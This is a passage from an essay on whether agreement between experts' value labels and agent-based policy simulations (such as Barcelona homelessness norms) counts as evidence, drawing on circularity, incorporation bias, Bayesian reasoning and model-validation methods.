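and a small fine on the same person raises it. For the five people this comes to 4.27, so a small payment to anyone except the richest reduces inequality. In a large population with a Gini of 0.5, which is about the Barcelona baseline, the threshold is at 75% of the population. Taking a little money from anyone in the poorer three-quarters therefore raises the index. By the time a modeller has written "if the agent sleeps on the street, subtract 500", the direct effect on inequality has a known sign, and only a change in behaviour could reverse it.

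Some methods for building policy models make this kind of link likely. Perello-Moragues and colleagues recommend compiling the list of indicators "in a circular way". The modeller starts with a measure of success, finds policy instruments that involve it, looks for other measures that those instruments involve, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. Their water example includes a subsidy that lowers the cost of water for vulnerable households, and an indicator for the share of household income spent on utilities. This is a good procedure for designing a policy, since an instrument ought to affect its target. But the resulting indicator is a weak test of whether the subsidy helps, because making water cheaper almost by definition reduces the share of income spent on utilities. A simulation would add information if its households responded to the lower price by using more water, because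 their bills might then fall by less than the subsidy, or not at all.

The obvious check is to compare the simulation with the fixed-behaviour baseline. If the baseline arithmetic gives 0.571 and the simulation gives 0.56, the part worth discussing is the difference of about 0.01, which is the total effect of the simulated people's behaviour on the index.

### The measure suits the label

Values have no natural units, so someone has to choose one, and a person who has already seen the labels can choose a unit that fits them. A more formal definition of the outcome can look like a protection against this. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, give such a definition, building on earlier work by a group that included two of the Barcelona modellers, Carles Sierra and Nardine Osman. They treat a norm as something that changes how the world moves from one state to the next. The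 norm is aligned with a value to the extent that, under the norm, the world moves towards states that someone prefers in the light of that value:

$$D^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|} \mathrm{Pr}^{\alpha}_{v}\left(p_I^d,\, p_F^d\right)$$

- $P$ is the set of paths the world can take when norm $n$ applies, and $|p|$ is the number of steps in path $p$.
- $p_I^d$ and $p_F^d$ are the states before and after step $d$.
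- $\mathrm{Pr}^{\alpha}_{v}$ is a number from −1 to 1 for how much person $\alpha$, judging by value $v$, prefers the state after the step to the state before it. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite sign, but its worked example uses this one.)

The formula averages the preference over the steps of each path and over all the paths. In the worked example, a self-driving car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays safe, so no step makes anything better or worse and the alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", it can go from safe to unsafe, which scores −0.2, and from there to an accident, which scores −0.4. The average over four paths is about −0.22, so the slow norm is better aligned with safety.

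The calculation is transparent, but −0.2 and −0.4 are assumed, and different numbers would change the size of the gap. Averaging also requires an assumption about how likely each path is. Barez and Torr treat all paths as equally likely for simplicity, even though their example lists a probability for each transition, so a rare accident counts as much as a common one.

When a norm affects more than one person, the modeller's choice of whose preferences to count and how to combine them can even decide whether the norm counts as aligned with a value. Suppose that the police move people who sleep in a shopping street to a shelter at the edge of the city, and that the value is safety. There is only one step, so the alignment is the preference for that step. A shopkeeper who feels safer scores it +0.5. A man the police moved scores it −0.6, because someone robbed him in that shelter last winter.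 Their average is −0.05, so the norm counts as slightly misaligned with safety. If a second shopkeeper agrees with the first, the average becomes +0.13 and the norm counts as aligned. If the modeller instead uses the score of whoever is worst off, the result is −0.6 with or without the second shopkeeper. What happens to the man is the same in all these versions. Barez and Torr acknowledge that the choice between utilitarian and egalitarian ways of combining preferences can profoundly influence the outcome.

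The description of the state matters as much as the preferences. Another of their examples is a 20% income tax, which changes a payday from "money plus salary" to "money plus 80% of salary". The state in this example contains only one person's money. Anybody who prefers more money will score the tax as a loss, because the state leaves out the schools or hospitals that the tax pays for.

One way to detect a measure chosen to fit the conclusion is to compute a few others that the same experts would have accepted beforehand, and check whether the policies still rank in the same order. In the Barcelona simulation, a count of homeless agents would have favoured the housing norm, but the Gini coefficient did not. This suggests that Aguilera and colleagues did not pick the Gini to fit the labels. Perello-Moragues and colleagues suggest a tougher test, which is whether a model is robust enough for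 someone to defend its outcomes in a public hearing.

### Adjusting the numbers until the results look right

Agent-based models have many parameters that nobody has measured, such as how quickly a homeless person's need for company grows. Modellers try some values, look at the output and adjust them. If they know what the experts expect, they may keep adjusting until the results match. This may not feel like cheating, because a surprising result often does come from a bad parameter.

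A model that contains no information about a policy can still match the experts' labels if enough parameter settings are tried. Suppose each setting has an independent one-half chance of giving the direction the experts expect for a single policy. Trying up to five settings then gives a 97% chance of finding one that agrees with them. The chance that a given setting matches six labels at once is only one in 64, but with 100 settings the chance of finding at least one that does is still 79%. Real settings are not independent, since neighbouring ones give similar results, so these figures exaggerate the risk for small adjustments.

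In the Barcelona trial runs, the modellers watched wealth, among other things, and their Gini coefficient is also based on wealth. Aguilera and colleagues do not report whether any norms were active then. If none were, the tuning could have shifted the baseline without favouring either group of norms.

Published papers usually report only the final settings. A reader can look for a record of the earlier ones and for the date the modellers froze the parameters. Without these, it helps to rerun the model with other values the modellers would have considered plausible. If the policy's effect changes direction when the need for company is set to grow slightly faster, the effect depends more on the tuning than on the policy.

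### Choosing only clear-cut policies

Three of the Barcelona norms give people money or a home, and the other three take away money, freedom or a home. Most people could sort these into two groups without a specialist lawyer. Other norms are harder to sort, such as a rule that a hostel admits only people who are sober, a rent cap that may protect tenants but lead some landlords to stop letting their flats, or a benefit that goes only to people who attend a training course. Experts would disagree about some of these, and they might learn something new from a simulation that represented how landlords or claimants react.

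A study that leaves out hard cases will find more agreement between experts and simulations than there is on policies in general. If experts and a simulation each get the direction right for 95% of clear cases and 50% of hard ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 90% of the clear cases and half of the hard ones. A list of only clear cases then gives about 90% agreement, while an even mixture gives about 70%.

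The choice of patients can greatly affect how accurate a medical test appears. Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues (2024), in *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, compared studies of tests for blood clots. For laboratory tests, studies with doubtful patient selection reported a specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears) 16.3 percentage points higher than other studies. But they also reported a sensitivity (the share of ill people whom the test detects) 7.6 points lower, so poor selection does not always make a test look better. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a combined measure of accuracy and adjusted for the other design problems and for which review the studies came from.

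Readers of a policy study can look for a list of the policies that the researchers considered and left out. If there is no list, they can check whether the study includes at least one policy on which well-informed people disagree.

### The same mistake in other fields

Doctors, psychologists and neuroscientists have names for this kind of error, and some have tried to measure how much damage it does.

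Incorporation bias occurs in studies of diagnostic tests when the test under study helps to determine the "true" diagnosis. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study of whether a hand X-ray predicts that a broken finger will need surgery. Surgeons use the X-ray to decide whether to operate, so it naturally predicts their decision. The paper finds the same fault in three studies of how well police officers recognise drug impairment, all of which used a roadside sobriety test both as the test under study and as the standard for judging it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that the bias often occurs when the standard is a clinician's judgement. An expert who helps to write a simulation's rules and later finds its results plausible is in much the same position.

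Incorporation bias can be common. According to *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of blood tests for infection in newborns, 10 of 18 studies compared the new test with an older one that was itself part of the standard for the diagnosis. The size of the effect is less clear. Rutjes (2004), in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, found that evidence on incorporation bias was lacking at the time. Twenty years later, Boschetti and colleagues estimated the effect of doubtful reference standards in general, whether the fault was incorporation or something else. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result in ill people by the odds in healthy people. The ratio was 1.22 times as high in the doubtful studies, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 2.41, which is compatible with substantial inflation, no effect or a reduction.

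In psychology, criterion contamination means that the measure used to check a test is influenced by the test itself. Suppose an employer gives applicants a sales aptitude test and asks supervisors to rate the people it hired a year later. If the supervisors have seen the scores, they may rate the high scorers more generously. Even if the scores are unrelated to actual performance, supervisors might give them half as much weight as performance. If scores and performance vary equally, the correlation between score and rating will then be about 0.45, which many employers would take as a sign of an excellent test. The same problem can arise in policy modelling when a panel knows the labels while judging whether the simulated outcomes look harmful. The modellers can easily prevent this by hiding the labels from the panel.

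Rubinov's *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) defines circular analysis as testing a model in a way that almost invariably accepts it, and then accepting it because of that test. In one form, researchers mistake noise for a discovery. A teaching page by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, demonstrates this with simulated brain data in which two conditions have the same effect. When researchers use the same data to choose a brain region and to compare the conditions in it, the difference appears significant (p < 0.01). Choosing the region with independent data removes the distortion.

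Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured how much a similar mistake matters with real brain scans. They tried to predict young people's age, reasoning ability and attention problems from the connections between brain regions. The correct procedure is to choose the most informative connections using one group of people and test the predictions on others. The circular version is to choose the connections using everyone, including the people in the test.

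| Predicted trait | Correlation, correct procedure | Increase from circular selection |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The mistake barely changed the results for age, which the scans do predict, but it made the scans appear to predict attention problems reasonably well when they don't. If value labels work similarly, circularity will do the most harm for policies whose effects nobody understands, the ones people most want to simulate. But not every leak inflates results. When Rosenblatt and colleagues corrected for variables such as age using everyone's data at once, the predictions got slightly worse.

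The other form of circular analysis presents existing knowledge as new, and it is the closer parallel to a coded fine that makes poor people poorer. In Rubinov's made-up example, a feature of a brain network scores 3.02. Networks generated from a weak "strawman" model score 2.72, so the feature looks like a discovery (p < 0.01). But networks generated from a benchmark model, which includes what neuroscientists already know about the brain, score 3.00, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.36). In a policy simulation, a run without any policies corresponds to the strawman, and the fixed-behaviour baseline corresponds to the benchmark. Rubinov found at least one circular analysis of this form in 56% of the network neuroscience studies evaluated, and roughly extrapolated this to more than 3,000 studies in a decade. These figures measure how common the error is, not how many of the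 conclusions were wrong.

### Every model needs assumptions

A modeller could fairly object that this criticism would count against every simulation. No one can simulate a city without assuming things about it, and the people who know most about homelessness are the obvious ones to ask. Melnyk and colleagues agree that building a model takes many assumptions and choices, which the modellers' own values may bias. They recommend that modellers state their assumptions explicitly. This lets others dispute the assumptions, but a result built into the model is still not a finding.

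Statisticians have had a similar argument about using the same data twice. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* disputes the general rule, held by some critics of bad research practice, that researchers may use data only once to test a hypothesis. It quotes a more careful version from the neuroscience literature, which says that reusing data invalidates a test if the result depends on how the researchers selected the data even when there is no real effect. Similarly, relying on experts' knowledge in a simulation is harmless if the simulation's result could still have contradicted their label had the label been wrong.

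Many assumptions do not build the experts' conclusion into the model. For example, the law sets the amount of a fine, so an expert who tells the modeller that amount does not influence whether people in the model respond to it. Assumptions that are well supported by other evidence are also safer, because they would be true whatever the experts thought of the policy. If the modeller only wants to know what would follow if the experts were right, the assumptions do not need to be independent of the experts' views, as long as nobody later cites the result as evidence that the experts are right.

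Whether an assumption is harmless can also depend on the question. A model might assume that medical care improves health. If the modeller wants to know whether homeless people would go to a doctor once they no longer had to register, this assumption does little harm as long as the agents don't base their decisions on it. If the question is whether dropping the requirement would improve homeless people's health, the assumption supplies half of the answer. In the example with the two sick people, the other half comes from the assumption that agents always get care when the law allows it.

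## When is agreement between experts and a simulation evidence, and how much?

A more general objection applies to simulations however carefully modellers choose their assumptions. A computer can only work out what its program and starting values imply. If this means that a simulation cannot provide new evidence, then a simulated rise in inequality shows nothing about Barcelona that the modellers had not already assumed, and its agreement with the experts does not support their judgement, even when the model is well built.

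### The argument against simulations as evidence

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, treats each run of a simulation as an argument with premises and a conclusion. His example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling and swings. The program starts with the gum's angle and speed, then repeatedly calculates the next angle from the last one:

$$\varphi(t_j) = \varphi(t_{j-1}) + \Delta t \cdot V(t_{j-1})$$

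Here $\varphi$ is the angle, $V$ is the speed at which it changes, and $\Delta t$ is a short time step. A similar rule updates the speed, using gravity, friction and any push from outside. The starting values and the rules are the premises, and the later positions are the conclusion.

Applied to a fine for sleeping in the street, the argument against simulations as evidence goes like this:

1. A run starts from premises about the initial situation. Ana has 300 euros and sleeps in the street.
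2. The program's rules are further premises. Anyone who sleeps in the street loses 500 euros.
3. The computer derives the outcome from these premises, apart from small rounding errors. Ana ends up 200 euros in debt.
4. So the run establishes only a conditional claim: if the premises are true, the outcome is true.
5. The run gives no reason to believe the premises, because nobody observes the real city during it.
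6. People with good reason to believe the premises already had good reason to believe the outcome. Everyone else still has none.
7. So the run is not new evidence about the city.

Beisbart accepts most of this. He states the result of a simulation as a conditional, as in step 4, and he thinks experiments involve observing their target in a way that simulations do not. In his later paper *Opacity thought through* (2021), he distinguishes the outcome of a simulation (in the model, the sea rises by 0.44 metres) from its result (a certain level of emissions would raise the real sea by about that much). The assumptions justify the outcome, but scientists need further reasons to believe the result.

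He does not accept the conclusion, though. He thinks people gain new knowledge from simulations the same way they do from arguments. Nobody believes everything that follows from what they know, so working out a consequence can teach them something. This is an objection to step 6.

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments*, argue that randomness adds no new source of knowledge. This supports step 3 for the many agent-based models that use random numbers, which Beisbart's 2012 paper does not cover. For example, a modeller who draws incomes at random still gets only results that follow from the distribution she chose.

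*Why computer simulations are not inferences*, a reply to Beisbart, agrees that simulations follow the logic of valid arguments but denies that they justify beliefs in the same way. It calls them surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly run on the wrong kind of system. The distinction makes little practical difference for value labels, because an experiment on simulated people still needs some reason to think that real people would react similarly.

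### Evidence that someone else has evidence

Parker (2020) concedes in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* that a model contains no information beyond its assumptions. But readers of the result often don't know what those assumptions are or what evidence supports them.

In one of Parker's examples, Jane, a layperson, reads a forecast of 22 °C for tomorrow. She doesn't know the recent weather measurements or how the atmosphere behaves, but she can infer from the forecast that somebody has evidence that tomorrow will be 22 °C. Parker calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about other evidence. She compares it to a pathologist telling a patient that his tumour is benign. The patient may never have seen the test results and might not understand them, but he now has good reason to believe the diagnosis.

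Parker calls knowledge genuinely new if what a person knew before did not already justify it. Jane's knowledge of tomorrow's temperature meets this standard. But someone who knows their height, weight and the definition of body mass index learns nothing genuinely new by calculating that their index is 23.3. The number may still surprise them, in which case it is "psychologically new".

Sarah, an astrophysicist in another of Parker's examples, is in a similar position. She wants to know whether an undiscovered planet could explain the odd orbits of some icy bodies beyond Neptune, so she writes a simulation based on laws of gravity she already accepts. If the simulation reproduces those orbits, she has learned what her own knowledge implies. Parker thinks this can be as valuable as new knowledge, since Sarah can now reason and act on something she had not noticed.

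All this depends on whether the simulation is reliable. Parker counts a simulation system as reliable in a domain if most of the results it would give there are accurate enough for the user's purpose. The domain can be as narrow as next-day high temperatures at Heathrow airport for one year. Jane can look up how often past forecasts were right, but Parker admits that scientists often lack the data to test a simulation in the domain they care about. Modellers of social policy usually lack such data too, especially if no government has enacted the law they simulate.

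Parker also explains that a simulation could teach something even to the people who supplied its assumptions, because the knowledge relevant to a question is often spread over many people. For example, a lawyer may know which fines the police issue, a social worker how long registration takes, and a doctor what a winter outdoors does to someone with bronchitis. A simulation that reliably combines what they know could give all three new knowledge.

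### Thought experiments that are too long to do in your head

*Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) compares simulations to thought experiments whose consequences follow from the premises, but not obviously. One example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation (described in *Computer Simulations in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Two groups live on a chessboard, and individuals move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Schelling found that mixed boards became fully segregated even if everyone had only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. The model contains no data about any real city, but it refutes the inference that a segregated city must have strongly prejudiced residents.

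Opacity also makes a simulation's results harder to explain. Bullock's *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds* cites the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's "law" that it is easier to build a system that behaves in an interesting way than to find out why it does. Until someone finds out why, a surprising effect of a fine could come from the fine itself or from an incidental choice, such as where the program puts the shelters.

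Bullock also distinguishes models by how secure the theory behind them is. A program that works out whether a rug fits in a room hardly seems like a model, because nobody disputes the geometry, but one that works out whether the rug will look good there has no agreed theory to rely on. Subtracting a fine from someone's savings is like the first program, while predicting whether they will sleep somewhere else to avoid the fine is closer to the second. So the most secure part of a policy simulation is often arithmetic that could be done on a calculator.

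### If the expert's opinion is the only input

Suppose a lawyer labels a fine as harmful to the poor. A modeller then writes a program based only on the lawyer's account of what fines do, and the program's inequality index rises.

On Beisbart's view, the run shows that if the lawyer is right about fines, inequality rises. A councillor can accept this and still doubt the lawyer.

On Parker's view, the result is a sign that somebody has evidence for the label, but here that person is the lawyer. A councillor who has never heard of her learns something from the simulation, but no more than from asking her. A councillor who already knows her opinion has taken it into account, and should not count it again because the simulation produces the same answer. The lawyer herself learns at most something psychologically new.

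The simulation is useful as an opaque thought experiment only if it has consequences the lawyer did not foresee, and a fine that simply makes poor people poorer has no such consequences.

The simulation can still deserve some weight if the lawyer's account is more detailed than her label. She may know how many of her clients the police fined last year, how many paid, and how many lost a room because of the fine. She probably knows this better than she knows how the fine affects inequality across the whole city. If these details together imply her label, that is a reason to trust it more, but if they imply the opposite, she has to revise either the label or some of the details. This works only if she didn't work backwards from the label to the details.

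### Putting a number on agreement

The value of agreement depends on how often the simulation would have agreed with a wrong label. Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 policies, 700 of them correctly. If we know nothing else about a particular policy, our credence (degree of belief) in its label should be 0.70. If an independent simulation agrees with 80% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones, it will agree with 560 correct labels and 90 wrong ones. Of the 650 labels it agrees with, 86% are therefore correct, so agreement raises our credence to 0.86.

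Now suppose that the simulation copies the expert's label with probability $c$, the dependence share. This could happen through any of the routes in the previous section, such as a rule that changes the outcome measure directly. If $c$ is 0.5, the simulation copies half of the labels, 350 correct and 150 wrong. In the other half, it agrees with 280 correct labels and 45 wrong ones. In total, 630 of its 825 agreements are with correct labels, so the credence rises only to 0.76.

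To get the general formula, let $s$ be the probability that an independent simulation agrees with a correct label (0.8 here) and $f$ the probability that it agrees with a wrong one (0.3). Agreement can come from copying or from an independent verdict, so:

$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{correct}) = c + (1-c)s$$

$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong}) = c + (1-c)f$$

The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable agreement is if the label is correct than if it is wrong, is the first of these divided by the second:

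$$LR(c) = \frac{c + (1-c)s}{c + (1-c)f}$$

A credence of $p$ before the simulation then becomes:

$$p' = \frac{p \cdot LR(c)}{p \cdot LR(c) + 1 - p}$$

| Dependence share $c$ | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Credence after agreement | Chance of disagreement | Credence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 0.86 | 35% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.76 | 17.5% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 3.5% | 0.40 |
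| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0% | Never happens |

Even a small chance of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.67 to 2 when $c$ is only one in six. An independent simulation rarely agrees with a wrong label, so even a few copied agreements make up a large share of all agreements with wrong labels (40% in this case).

Readers can't determine $c$ from a published result, so they have to estimate it from what they know about who supplied the rules and who adjusted them. They will often be very unsure. If a reader thinks $c$ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, agreement should raise the credence to between 0.72 and 0.82.

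### Disagreement is worth more

A simulation that copies the label never disagrees with it, so a disagreement must come from an independent verdict. Its likelihood ratio is:

$$\frac{(1-c)(1-s)}{(1-c)(1-f)} = \frac{1-s}{1-f} = \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

When the simulation disagrees with the experts, the dependence share $c$ cancels out of the calculation. Disagreement lowers the credence from 0.70 to 0.40 for any $c$ below 1, and a higher $c$ only makes disagreement rarer. A study that used the same experts at every stage can therefore still be informative when it contradicts them, even though its agreement with them is very weak evidence.

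Unfortunately, disagreement is also what prompts modellers to change their models. Suppose that whenever the first version disagrees with the expert, the modeller revises it with probability $r$ until it agrees, and publishes only the final version. The probability that the published version agrees with a correct label is then:

$$s + r(1-s) = r + (1-r)s$$

This is the earlier formula with $r$ in place of $c$, and the same holds for wrong labels. So revising the model until it agrees weakens agreement as evidence in the same way as copying does. If the modeller would always have revised a disagreeing model until it agreed, agreement is no evidence to a reader who cannot see the earlier versions, even if the first version agreed.

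The two problems can also combine. If there is a 50% chance of copying and a 50% chance of revision after a disagreement, the combined dependence share is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and agreement raises the credence only to 0.73.

A modeller should fix real mistakes, but doing so weakens agreement as evidence if she looks for them only after a disagreement. Suppose she looks for a mistake after every disagreement, fixes what she finds, and gets one new, independent result. The published version will agree with 96% of correct labels and 51% of wrong ones, so agreement raises the credence to 0.81 instead of 0.86. She could avoid this by searching just as hard for mistakes when the first result agrees.

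### What these figures assume

The 0.8, the 0.3 and the starting credence are invented. The calculation shows how much copying would reduce the value of agreement with a simulation of that accuracy, but not how accurate any real simulation is.

It also assumes that copying is equally likely for correct and wrong labels. Modellers may rely most on experts when they know little about a policy themselves, and the experts may be wrong more often about such policies. If so, agreement is even weaker evidence for the label than the table shows, and could even count slightly against it.

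Even without copying, the modeller and the expert can make the same mistake. If both have read a report that wrongly claims the police collect most fines, the simulation will tend to agree with the expert when she is wrong, so $f$ should be higher. With $f = 0.6$, agreement from a simulation with no copying raises the credence only from 0.70 to 0.76.

The result about disagreement assumes that a simulation that copies the label always agrees with it, but real programs have bugs. Suppose $c$ is 0.9 and a bug reverses the verdict in 5% of the cases where the simulation would otherwise have copied the label. Most disagreements with correct labels will then come from bugs, and a disagreement lowers the credence to about 0.57 instead of 0.40. It is therefore reasonable to suspect the program first when a simulation built mostly from an expert's account disagrees with her. Once somebody has checked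 the program and found no bugs, the disagreement regains most of its weight as evidence.

### More runs do not mean more policies

The sample size for testing whether labels match outcomes is the number of labelled policies, not the number of simulation runs, so a paper that reports thousands of runs may still have a small sample. More runs give more precise estimates of what each policy does in the model, but they don't add any labels to compare with those estimates.

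With six policies, of which experts have labelled three as harmful, there are

$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6!}{3!\,3!} = 20$$

ways to choose the three. Suppose the simulation separates the two groups perfectly, so that every policy labelled harmful has a worse outcome than every other policy. Someone who handed out the labels at random would have achieved this one time in twenty. No number of runs can make the chance smaller. More policies can: with eight policies split evenly it is one in 70, and with ten it is one in 252.

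In Barcelona, two norms labelled non-discriminatory and one labelled discriminatory had almost the same effect on inequality. Depending on the exact order of these three, random labels would have done at least as well as the experts' in between one and four cases out of twenty. (This ranks each possible set of three "harmful" norms by how high they come in the order of outcomes.)

Ruling out random labels also adds little evidence, since nobody thinks that specialist lawyers guess. A simulation that copied every label would separate the groups perfectly, so perfect separation cannot show whether the experts were well informed or the model was circular.

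Several policies can even be worth less than one if the copying affects all of them together. Compare the hypothesis that all six labels are correct with the hypothesis that all six are wrong, and suppose the simulation agrees with every label. The likelihood ratio depends heavily on how copying works:

| How copying works | Likelihood ratio of six agreements |
|---|---|
| No copying | About 360 |
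| 50% chance of copying, separately for each policy | About 7 |
| 50% chance that the simulation copies all six labels | 1.26 |

In the last case, six agreements are weaker evidence than a single agreement, which has a ratio of 1.38. An independent simulation that is right 80% of the time would agree with all six correct labels only 26% of the time, while one that copies would always agree. Perfect agreement therefore raises the probability of copying from 50% to 79%, even if all the labels are correct.

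If copying is all or nothing, a single disagreement shows that the simulation copied none of the expert's labels. If it agrees with five labels and contradicts the sixth, each of the five agreements therefore has its full likelihood ratio of 2.67. In practice, a modeller may have copied the expert's view of fines but worked out the effects of eviction independently. A disagreement about eviction would then not show whether the rule for fines was copied.

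### Using the same evidence twice

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. In the worked example, the chance that the simulation disagrees with a wrong label is 0.7 × (1 − $c$). This is 70% without copying, 35% if $c$ is 0.5, and 7% if $c$ is 0.9, which is too low for the test to be severe. This approach is useful when an NGO and a finance ministry can't agree on a starting credence, because it doesn't require one.

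The philosopher John Worrall calls evidence "use-novel" if nobody used it to construct the theory, and argues that evidence used to construct a theory gives it much less support. By this rule, a poverty model gets little support from matching labels that its builders tuned it to match.

Mayo's standard is more permissive here. On her view, constructing a claim to fit the data is a problem only if the procedure could easily have led to a false claim. For example, a teacher who averages the marks of everyone in a class and reports the result has constructed a claim to fit the data, but the claim passes a severe test because this procedure would hardly ever give a wrong average.

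The most relevant dispute is about whether scientists may use the same past observations both to calibrate climate models and to confirm them. A common view is that they must not, since this would be double-counting. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that double-counting is entirely proper if one measures support by comparing likelihoods. They accept that strong claims about climate models are often unwarranted, but do not think double-counting is to blame.

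A simple case from Werndl's slides, *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, shows that the same data can legitimately both set a theory's constant and support that theory over a rival. In one theory, a quantity grows in proportion to time ($y = mt$), and in the other, it grows with the square of time ($y = nt^2$). Neither theory specifies its constant. If the measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 8 and 18, they show that $n$ must be 2. They also support the second theory over the first, because no value of $m$ comes close to fitting all three.

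Mathias Frisch, a philosopher of science, replied to Steele and Werndl that successful predictions can confirm a model more strongly than a fit to the data used to tune it. Steele and Werndl's later work also leaves some room for the intuition against double-counting, which means using the same data to tune a model and to confirm it. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they find that classical hypothesis testing can involve double-counting, but that cross-validation, a held-out test repeated with different parts of the data set aside, upholds part of the intuition. In *Calibration and Confirmation in Geophysical Models* (2016), Werndl says that the answer depends on which framework of confirmation one adopts.

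I don't think the 2013 argument would justify a policy model that its builders tuned to match experts' labels, because the argument is about observations.

 

Climate scientists calibrate their models against temperature records, which the real climate produced. By contrast, a match with an expert's label shows only that the model fits the expert's opinion, however often one uses the label.

Comparing likelihoods suggests a stricter way to rerun the model with other plausible settings, by searching for ones that make its output match the opposite label. If the search succeeds, the original match was not evidence for the expert's label. If it fails, the match depends on the model's rules rather than its tuning, and the remaining question is whether those rules came from the expert.

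### Agreement between several models

A second model may help with these problems if it makes different simplifications from the first. If both models give the same result, that result probably does not depend on any one simplification. The biologist Richard Levins made this argument in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models can also agree because they share an assumption, and that agreement proves little unless at least one of the models is known to be true.

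The formula for copying also applies to a second model, with $c$ as the probability that it merely repeats the first model's verdict. Suppose that agreement from one independent model has raised the credence in a label from 0.70 to 0.86. Agreement from a second model raises it to 0.94 if the two models are fully independent and to 0.90 if there is a 50% chance of repetition, but leaves it at 0.86 if repetition is certain.

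Using different programmers and software does not make two models independent evidence. If both teams learned what happens to people who cannot pay a fine from the same legal charity, both models will contain the charity's mistakes. A cruder model that took its payment rates from court records would be a better check, because the charity's beliefs did not affect who paid.

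## Which validation methods in agent-based modelling test more than the model's own assumptions?

Most methods for checking agent-based models bring in less outside evidence than court records would. A modeller can consult experts, vary the assumptions and even have a second team rebuild the program without learning anything new about the city. Fitting the model to data does bring in facts, but the modeller adjusts the model to match them. The hardest tests for a wrong model to pass are reproducing several observed patterns at once and predicting data that nobody used to build it. Even these tests provide evidence about a value label only if the data show how people responded to a policy.

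### Asking experts whether it looks right

Modellers usually show experts the rules, an animation of a run or some charts, and ask whether anything looks wrong. In a stricter version, the experts get a mix of real and simulated records, such as a month of admissions to a shelter, and try to tell them apart. If they can, the model has a fault, and they can often name it. For example, a social worker might notice that nobody in the simulated records returns after leaving.

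TU Delft's *Validation and model use*, a set of teaching slides, lists several weaknesses of this method. Experts may understand what has happened better than what could happen, and they may guess how the model works instead of finding out. Modellers may also choose experts who already agree with the kind of result the model gives.

Expert review can expose a bad rule, but it will rarely expose a false label, because experts tend to accept the results they expected.

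### Fitting the model to data

Calibration can show that something is wrong with a model's rules if no reasonable parameter values bring the output close to the data. But a model with many adjustable parameters can often fit the data even if its mechanism is absurd.

Heath, Hill and Ciarallo (2009), in *A Survey of Agent-Based Modeling Practices (January 1998 to July 2008)*, illustrate this with a queue at a single counter. A modeller could replace the customers with simulated bugs that wander, eat and reproduce, and let the bugs' lifespan and birth rate stand for measures such as the average wait. An algorithm then adjusts the bugs until the numbers match the queue's. The output is right, but nobody would use this model to decide whether to open a second counter.

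A sensible mechanism can have a similar problem. Suppose two models reproduce last year's count of rough sleepers in a city that doesn't fine them. In one, fined people move to another district, while in the other they stay and fall into debt. The models give identical results until the police start issuing fines, so last year's data give no reason to prefer either. Calibration can provide evidence against a label about fines only if some of the data come from a place or time with fines.

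### Varying the assumptions

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller reruns the model with different parameter values and records how much the result changes. Many modellers vary one parameter at a time, which can miss combinations of values that change the result a lot.

In an invented example, experts have labelled a rent subsidy of 100 euros a month as good for poor tenants. Landlords respond by raising every poor tenant's rent by some share of the subsidy. Some tenants never claim the subsidy but still pay the higher rent.

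| Rent increase, as a share of the subsidy | Tenants who never claim | Average gain per tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | +40 euros |
| 60% | 30% | +10 euros |
| 30% | 60% | +10 euros |
| 60% | 60% | −20 euros |

Someone who starts from the first row and changes one number at a time would conclude that the subsidy helps in every case, but changing both numbers together reverses the result.

Sensitivity analysis is useful because it identifies which numbers to measure. If a survey then found rent increases and non-claimants both at 60%, that would cast doubt on the label, but the evidence would come from the survey. Sensitivity analysis also cannot test anything the modeller left out. If the program doesn't allow landlords to sell their flats, no setting will show what happens when they do.

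### Rebuilding the model from its description

A second team can write a new program from the published description alone and compare its results with those of the original. This catches two kinds of fault described in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009). An error is a mismatch between what the developer thinks the program does and what it does. An artefact occurs when the program works as intended but an incidental assumption causes a result that the developer credits to the main assumptions.

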